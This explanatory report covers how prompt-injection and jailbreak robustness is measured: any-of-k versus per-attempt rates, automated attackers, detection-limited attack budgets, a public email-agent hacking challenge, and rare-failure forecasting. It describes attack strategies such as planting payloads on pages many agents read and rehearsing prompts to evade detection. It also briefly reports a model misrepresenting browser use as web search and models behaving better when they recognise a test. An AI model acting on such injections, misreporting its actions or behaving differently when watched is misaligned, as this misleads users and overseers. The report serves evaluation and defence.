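With auto mode, a set of safeguards that combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. At the 95% confidence level, this result is still compatible with a true any-of-10 rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios. The same calculation over all 1,290 attempts would give an upper limit of 0.23% for the average failure rate, but only if attempts at the same scenario were independent.

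### One model, two systems

The September card also gives new coding results for Opus 5, on the same 40 scenarios and with the same version of Shade. The attempt rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27.

The reason is probably that Gray Swan's September tests were the first to include the fallback in Anthropic's products, which screen requests for dangerous hacking or biology content and can pass flagged ones to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the coding requests sent to Opus 5, and it is much easier to hijack than Opus 5. Sonnet 5, which had no fallback in this test, still failed in seven scenarios.

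Fable 5.1 shows the effect more sharply. In the published results, attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% rate is the right figure for someone who uses the product on similar tasks, while a researcher comparing models would want the results for direct answers. Those direct answers are few and probably come from an unusual selection of requests, so they don't establish that Fable 5.1 alone would have resisted the attacks in every scenario.

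Gray Swan had also trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. Again it practised on the 40 scenarios used in the test:

| Model, with thinking | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 | 15.8% | 35 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 | 12.8% | 36 |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 | 34.1% | 39 |
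| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 | 18.2% | 40 |

Here the any-of-200 rate barely distinguishes the entries. All of them are between 35 and 40 scenarios, although the attempt rates run from 13% to 91%. On Opus 5, the probes cut the attempt rate from 91% to 18%, but the scenario count didn't change. The probes would therefore greatly reduce the chance of success for an attacker with one attempt, but would make little difference to one with 200. Anthropic calls the attacker in this test highly permissive and doesn't expect real attackers to match it, but still plans to use the test as its main one for coding.

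Opus 5's any-of-200 rate is 68% against one version of Shade and 100% against the other, with the same scenarios, budget and safeguards. The per-attempt rate differs even more, at 2.68% and 90.93%. The choice of attack can affect the result as much as the choice between an average and an any-of-k rate.

### The shared benchmark across developers

The shared benchmark allows some comparison between companies because all the models face the same attacks. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were 20.0% for Sol (the most capable), 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

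Anthropic gives one-attempt rates for three of these models in its text:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 15 | Formula's prediction, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was about 15 times as likely as Opus 5 to fail on one attempt and 10 times as likely to fail at least once in 15 attempts. Anthropic quotes the tenfold figure, although the one-attempt rates would have made its competitor look worse. The formula is furthest off for GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its error can be larger when failures are common. When failures are very rare, few scenarios would produce two in 15 attempts, so the any-of-15 rate is close to 15 times the one-attempt rate.

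For this ranking, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra protection against injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include some. Any effect should favour the competitors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models that people attacked in the original competition, so the benchmark contains attacks written specifically for it, and Anthropic warns against comparing its score with the others. A fixed set of attacks also doesn't measure how well a model would withstand someone who keeps developing new ones. Opus 5 had the best score on the July benchmark, but the stronger Shade attacker later succeeded against it in all 40 coding scenarios.

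By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic had stopped reporting results for some older models that people had attacked in recent competitions, which allowed it to include more scenarios and attacks. The new results for three Claude models were:

| Model, including fallback | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
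| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate outside Anthropic, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most other models were between 24% and 53%. Qwen 3.8's results exclude the computer-use scenarios, which could affect its total a lot, since most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came from computer use.

Opus 5's any-of-15 rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. The model was the same, but the September test used different scenarios and attacks and had the fallback turned on. In that test, Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate was about twice Opus 5's. Comparing Gemini's September rate with Opus 5's July rate would make Gemini look almost five times as easy to attack.

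The rates for Fable 5.1 also rest on very few successes. Five of Gray Swan's 7,124 attempts (0.07%) succeeded, one of them against the fallback model. Multiplying that rate by 10 and 15 gives almost exactly the published 0.7% and 1.0%. All three points on the curve depend on the same five successes, and another run could easily have produced two or ten.

Anthropic says that attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 1.13% of the runs that went to a fallback model and 1.43% of the others, which works out to about 1.25% overall. The published one-attempt rate is 0.6%. Giving each scenario equal weight, instead of each run, could produce such a difference if the scenarios with more attacks were easier to break. There is no explanation in the card, so readers may not know what the tester averaged over even when a result is described as "success on one attempt".

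### Retiring a benchmark that has stopped separating models

The shared benchmark replaced Agent Red Teaming, an older benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic stopped reporting Agent Red Teaming results because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the results barely distinguished a new model from the last one or from a competitor's. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces an automated attacker, similarly reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations.

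When average failure rates are close to zero, testers can recover some information by raising k. If two models fail on 0.1% and 0.2% of attempts, with failures spread evenly, their any-of-100 rates would be about 10% and 18%. But this takes many more runs and magnifies any errors by the judge, and developers have mostly used harder attacks instead. Anthropic prefers the new benchmark partly because it gives more signal at low attempt counts. With the stronger Shade attacker, the any-of-200 rate is saturated at the high end of the scale, while the average still separates the models.

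Trends across system cards are hard to read because the tests keep changing. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 showed the usual gap between the two rates especially clearly. VentureBeat reports that every attack on Opus 4.6 as a coding agent failed, even with 200 attempts. But when the model controlled a computer through its screen, with thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%.

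Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, so one scenario would change the result by seven points. The three scenarios outside the 11 seem to have resisted all 200 attempts, although the average attack success rate was 17.8%.

Later models did much better at computer use. The table again covers tests with thinking on and without the probes:

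| Model | Card | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | July | 7.14% | 7 |
| Opus 5 | July | 0.54% | 1 |
| Opus 5 | September | 0.18% | 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 0.07% | 2 |

The fall since Opus 4.8 is too large to be noise, but the two measures rank the models in the last two rows differently on safety. Five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, and two succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Anthropic treats the difference in successful attempts as indistinguishable from noise, and the difference of one scenario is no stronger as evidence.

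Coding results appear to have moved the other way, from no successes against Opus 4.6 to successes in 7.03% of attempts against the newer Opus 4.8. An attacker with more training or a different set of scenarios could explain the rise just as well as a weaker model could. To measure progress, a developer has to test old and new models against the same attacks, as Anthropic does within each card.

### What other developers publish

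OpenAI usually publishes robustness as a score, where higher is better. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, lists GPT-6 Sol at 97.13% and the smaller GPT-6 Luna at 95.80% against injections hidden in outside material. On a test of whether the models keep to the instructions with the highest authority, Sol scores 99.99% and Luna 99.79%. The figures come from the models' system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

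A single score doesn't show how the model would do under repeated attack. If the 97.13% is the share of individual attempts that GPT-6 Sol resisted, its any-of-100 rate could be anywhere from 2.87% to about 95%, depending on how much the failures cluster. If it is the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt in a series, the average failure rate could be far below 2.87%. Either way, the score can't be fairly compared with Anthropic's 1.0% for Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts.

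OpenAI does publish results at several budgets for another kind of attack, jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. According to 鲍, both GPT-6 models resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested. This is stronger evidence of improvement than a single score, because it shows that the ranking did not reverse at any of those budgets. The same kind of chart for prompt injection would let customers compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's at the same k, although the attacks would still differ.

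The rates above describe models from earlier in the year, and both companies have since released newer ones. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

Outside testers have to choose a denominator too. In June 2026, the red team tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using the same list of 7,826 harmful intents for most of its attacks on both models. Its step-by-step attack on Fable 5 had 477 successes. These appear to count intents, not attempts, since each success is assigned only to the step where the attack first worked. A rate based on them would be an any-of-k rate, with k set by the number of steps. But one of the red team's iterative campaigns covered only part of the list, so dividing that campaign's successes by 7,826 would make Fable 5 look safer than it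 was.

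## Which number fits which deployment risk

In Anthropic's July coding test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 33% of scenarios. Which figure a company should plan around depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how the harm grows with the number of failures. A shop's hundredth wrong refund costs it about as much as its first, but most of the damage from a leaked password comes from the first leak.

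### How harm adds up

If every failure costs the same, the calculation needs only the average failure rate:

expected loss = N · p · c

The expected loss is Npc, where N is the number of uses, p is the average failure rate over those uses, and c is the cost of one failure. Suppose a shop's assistant handles a million requests a month and gets 0.1% of them wrong, and each error costs the shop $20. The expected loss is $20,000 a month. Clustered failures make the loss vary more from month to month but don't change the expected loss.

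If one failure does all the damage, D, and later ones add nothing, the loss depends on the chance of at least one failure. For independent uses, that gives

expected loss = D · [1 − (1 − p)^N]

With a failure rate of one in a million, the chance grows with use as follows:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
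| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

In the first two rows, the chance of disaster is almost equal to the expected number of failures, so halving the failure rate halves the risk. At ten million uses, halving the failure rate would still leave a 99.3% chance of disaster. To bring the chance below 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in a billion.

The formula uses the overall average, which badly overestimated the success of attackers who keep trying the same goal, but it works here because each use is an independent random draw from the traffic. If 100 users each send one randomly chosen request, the imaginary models A and B both have a 63% chance of failing at least once. Their chances differ only when someone keeps resending the same request.

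For deliberate misuse, the chance of a catastrophic answer also grows with the number of attackers. If 50 people a year each have an independent 2% chance of getting one, the chance that at least one person succeeds that year is 64%. An any-of-k rate of 2% can therefore be too high for a service with many hostile users. If the attackers share jailbreaks, their chances are no longer independent, because one discovery can help all of them.

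Some attackers want many successes, such as a fraudster who needs thousands of scam emails. They care about the cost of each success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of working. At one cent per attempt and a 1% success rate, a usable email costs $1 on average. With a prompt that works 30% of the time, it costs about three cents. If each email earns the fraudster ten cents, the safeguard makes the business unprofitable only until someone finds the better prompt. A tester who averages over all prompts would miss this, because the fraudster will use the best one.

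### How detection limits the budget

An attacker's budget may end when the provider notices the attack. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the provider catches it with probability d and closes the account. The attacker gets another try with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − d), so the chance of eventual success is

p + p·r + p·r² + … = p / (1 − r) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, this is about 17%. Without detection, the attacker would eventually succeed. The table shows other combinations:

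| Success per attempt | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |

When the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) and the chance that it is detected (d) are both small, halving p has nearly the same effect as doubling d. Either change lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught from 17% to about 9%. A developer can therefore compare an improvement in the model's refusals with an improvement in monitoring.

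Evaluators can also use the formula to choose k for testing. At p = 1% and d = 5%, the attacker is as likely to succeed as one limited to about 18 attempts, so an any-of-20 rate would estimate this attacker's chance of success much better than an any-of-200 rate.

As with a fixed budget, the tester should apply the formula to each goal before averaging. The attacker's average chance of success is 17% against model A but still 1% against model B.

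If a provider bans accounts only after the third caught attempt, the attacker gets three such chances, and the probability of at least one success rises from 17% to 42%. For an attacker with ten accounts, each banned at the first caught attempt, it is 84%.

### Attackers who avoid the limit

In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target's exact set-up and each repeated attempt raises their risk of detection. On this view, an any-of-200 rate overstates the danger to most deployments.

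That is reasonable for someone who knows little about the target and has to attack it directly. But an attacker can spread attempts over many accounts or rehearse on a similar system. Hughes and colleagues found that successful text prompts worked about 30% of the time when resubmitted. If rehearsal produces a prompt that reliable, the attacker has a 90% chance of success even with d = 5%. The provider would see only the last few attempts, so its records would greatly understate the effort behind the attack.

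An attacker can also plant one instruction where many agents will read it, without needing to know who the victims will be. Anthropic warns that a single payload on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. If 100,000 agents each read a page once and it hijacks 0.1% of them, the attacker has made 100,000 attempts and the expected number of victims is 100.

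Detection can limit this attack too. Suppose each failed hijack exposes the page with probability d, after which providers block it everywhere at once. The expected number of hijacked agents is then

p / ((1 − p)d)

With p = 1%, that is about 0.2 agents if d = 5% and about 10 if d = 0.1%. But blocking is rarely instant, and if another 10,000 agents read the page before the block takes effect, the attacker gains about 100 more.

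The number of attempts a test should allow depends on what the attacker can do outside the provider's view. Ten may be more than enough to represent a stranger emailing one company's assistant, but two hundred may be too few for an attacker who has a copy of the same model or controls a web page that thousands of agents visit.

### Measuring effort in time

Counting attempts becomes awkward when the attacker needs many different answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures time instead. It presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, for an AI assistant that novices might use to cause large-scale harm. A red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each member gets in a given time.

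The developer then estimates the yearly harm:

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of misuse attempts a year, and D is the damage from a successful one. An "attempt" is a whole project lasting more than two weeks, not a single prompt. p(t) is the chance that the project succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce the risk by making each stage of the project take longer.

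Suppose a project needs 200 answers and an unprotected model would supply ten a day, so the work takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the work takes 120 days. If 40% of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 120, the safeguards cut the number of completed projects by a factor of eight. These figures are invented, but they show why whether a model gives one harmful answer may be a poor measure of this risk. A universal jailbreak, which works on every request, would shorten the project from 120 days to 50 if it took 30 days to find.

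Clymer and colleagues treat an account ban as a delay. The red team keeps its accounts during the main test, but the developer adds time for each ban that would have occurred. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks. This is more realistic than assuming a ban ends every attack, and it lets the developer calculate what stricter checks would achieve.

The method also covers risk after release. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, and the estimated risk took three months to cross the acceptable level, while the developer had promised to respond within one month. But Clymer and colleagues call the inputs behind the three-month figure highly uncertain. They also say the argument is difficult to make for threats where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. For those threats, an any-of-k rate is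 a closer measure of the risk, because a single success may be enough to cause the harm.

### What zero successes prove

A developer may test a system and see no failures. If each of n independent attempts has probability p of causing a failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate that is very close to 3/n for large n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above this limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

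In a 2026 public challenge, for example, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an email address to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and invited people to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the success rate is below about 0.05% with 95% confidence.

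An attack could still succeed within that limit. At a rate of 0.05%, another 1,000 similar emails would have a 39% chance of extracting the secret, and another 6,000 would have a 95% chance. The expected loss from 1,000 emails would be up to $39 if the secret is worth $100, which may be acceptable, but up to $3.9 million if it is worth $10 million.

The limit also assumes that the attempts were independent, which they weren't. Irarrázaval's account of the first three days, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders, including one person who sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each sender's emails were so alike that they amounted to one attempt, 2,000 people would give an upper limit of 0.15%.

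The agent also changed during the test. After a few hundred attacks, it began to skip emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. If only the first 500 emails resembled an attack on an unsuspecting assistant, the limit would be 0.6%.

Irarrázaval adds that most people made one-shot attempts, and that someone who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. Failed one-shot emails, however many there are, can't put an upper limit on that attacker's success rate. An earlier contest, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), also used an email assistant, but its participants knew which defences they faced and could adapt to them, so a result with no successful attacks would be stronger evidence there.

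The challenge also provides little evidence about other deployments, because it had only one secret. As an any-of-6,000 test, it covered one goal, which the attackers failed to achieve. At the same level of confidence, that result is compatible with a true any-of-6,000 rate of up to 95% across similar goals. Without safeguards, the same model failed at least once within 200 attempts in most of Anthropic's computer-use scenarios.

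Willison concludes that developers have made injections much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. A rate below 0.05% supports both points, because it is good news for someone worried about casual attacks but far too high for a system that thousands of people will attack and where a single failure is unacceptable.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

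Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from much smaller tests. For each query, they measured the chance that one answer would show the unwanted behaviour. They then defined three risks for a deployment with n queries:

| Measure | Meaning |
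|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest failure probability of any of the n queries |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose failure probability is above a chosen threshold |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer |

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ sharply. Suppose a service receives 10,000 queries, each with a 0.01% chance of failure. The worst-query risk is 0.01%, and the behaviour frequency is zero for any threshold above that. But the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, is 63%. A developer who looked only for dangerous individual queries would miss it.

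The forecasts rely on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous queries. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For the most dangerous of n queries, this gives

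−log p ≈ C · n^(−g)

C and g are constants from the fitted line. Hughes and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form to the share of requests broken, but here it describes one query. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −log p by two-thirds:

| Queries | Largest failure probability |
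|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

In the main experiments, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the target model would produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because estimating tiny probabilities by repeated sampling would have taken a lot of computation. This method is quick for a developer with access to the model's word probabilities, but it misses harmful answers worded differently.

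When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were that close. The misses could be very large, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to −log p for all the queries, was off by a factor of about 250 on average.

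Their forecasts underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a safety test, overestimating risk is better than underestimating it. SABER, which Feng and colleagues used to forecast any-of-1,000 rates, more often predicted too little risk.

The method also did fairly well in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, correctly predicting in 75% of cases whether the largest failure probability would exceed 50%. The test sampled answers and checked them for a substance-specific keyword. Such forecasts can help a developer decide where to test further, but a developer should hesitate to release a model based on one alone.

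All these forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries but didn't test this.

### Later work on rare failures

OpenAI has since tested a more direct way to make the test set resemble real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the average failure rate after release. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models.

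In the 13 cases where the frequency of disallowed content changed by at least half, the forecasts gave the correct direction 12 times, compared with 7 for a standard set of difficult prompts. The forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

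The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Over a million replies, an operator would have expected 17 cases and seen 352. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools worked.

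Replaying real conversations also reduces the problem of models recognising a test. An AI detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, an average failure rate from replayed conversations should be more trustworthy than one from traditional tests.

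Replaying traffic works poorly for very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing it at least once is under 10%.

Unknown types of failure are harder to rule out than known ones, because someone has to notice them first. If a known failure never appears in about 700,000 replies, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.0004% on its rate. Williams and colleagues could only rule out new types of failure with rates above about 0.003%. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new type only after ten examples, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. Under those assumptions, a type needs about 20 expected examples for the audit to reliably find it.

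In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They sample prompts, keep those with the worst results, and generate more like them, repeating this until they reach the failure they want to measure. If each of three stages keeps the worst 10%, and 20% of the final group counts as a failure, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. Some estimates needed only 200 evaluations.

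This method makes rare failures much easier to measure, but the results apply only to the chosen prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from the vocabulary of another language model, and they say their probabilities are not estimates of how often failures occur in deployment. A developer could use the method to compare two models under the same conditions, but would need prompts that resemble real traffic to use it in the loss formulas.

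*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that a staged method could measure the tiny failure probability of each query, and the method of Jones and colleagues could then extend those results to a larger deployment. This would reduce errors in the forecast's inputs, but the forecast would still fail if users or attackers began sending different kinds of query.

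### What regulators and safety institutes ask for

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to match their tests to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use. Developers can do this by adjusting factors such as computing power, rate limits and tools. By the same reasoning, a test for a service that allows 20 messages an hour should use a different k from a test for a model that anyone can download.

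The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also stresses continuous assessment of whether safeguards work. This matters for any-of-k rates because the realistic number of attempts, k, changes as attackers find better methods or providers improve detection.

CAISI, the US centre that ran the hijacking tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, advises testers to repeat attacks and to examine results for each task as well as the total. An agent that sends a harmless email to a stranger in 80% of tests and steals files in 5% has an average failure rate of 42.5%, which describes neither risk. With separate results, a company can weight each task by the harm it would cause.

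None of this determines what rate is acceptable. Anthropic says setting a precise numerical target for its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is difficult because real-world statistics can't support an estimate of the underlying risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly says that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but researchers still need better ways to relate that difficulty to overall risk. The loss formulas have the same problem because they require a value for D and an estimate of how many people will try.

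### Matching the number to the risk

One product often faces several risks. An email assistant may misfile ordinary messages, receive a targeted attack on its owner, and read a planted instruction that thousands of other assistants also read. Its developer would need a separate number for each risk. In the table, "unit" means what the tester should count or average over.

| Risk | Most useful number | Attack budget | Unit |
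|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday errors | Average failure rate, multiplied by the cost of a failure | None; each use counts once | Uses drawn from real traffic |
| Bulk misuse, such as fraud | Cost per success with the best prompt found | As many attempts as stay profitable | Successful outputs |
| One catastrophic answer | Any-of-k rate for deliberate misuse; chance of at least one failure in all traffic for accidents | All attempts before detection, across accounts and including rehearsal | Harmful goals for misuse; total uses for accidents |
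| Targeted hijack | Any-of-k rate at several small values of k, with and without rehearsal | Attempts the attacker can make before someone notices | Scenarios like the target's own |
| Mass-planted injection | Success rate per reading, multiplied by the number of readings | One attempt per reading, until providers block the payload | Agent runs that read the payload |
| A system that must work every time | All-of-k success rate | No attacker; k is the number of runs that must all succeed | Tasks |
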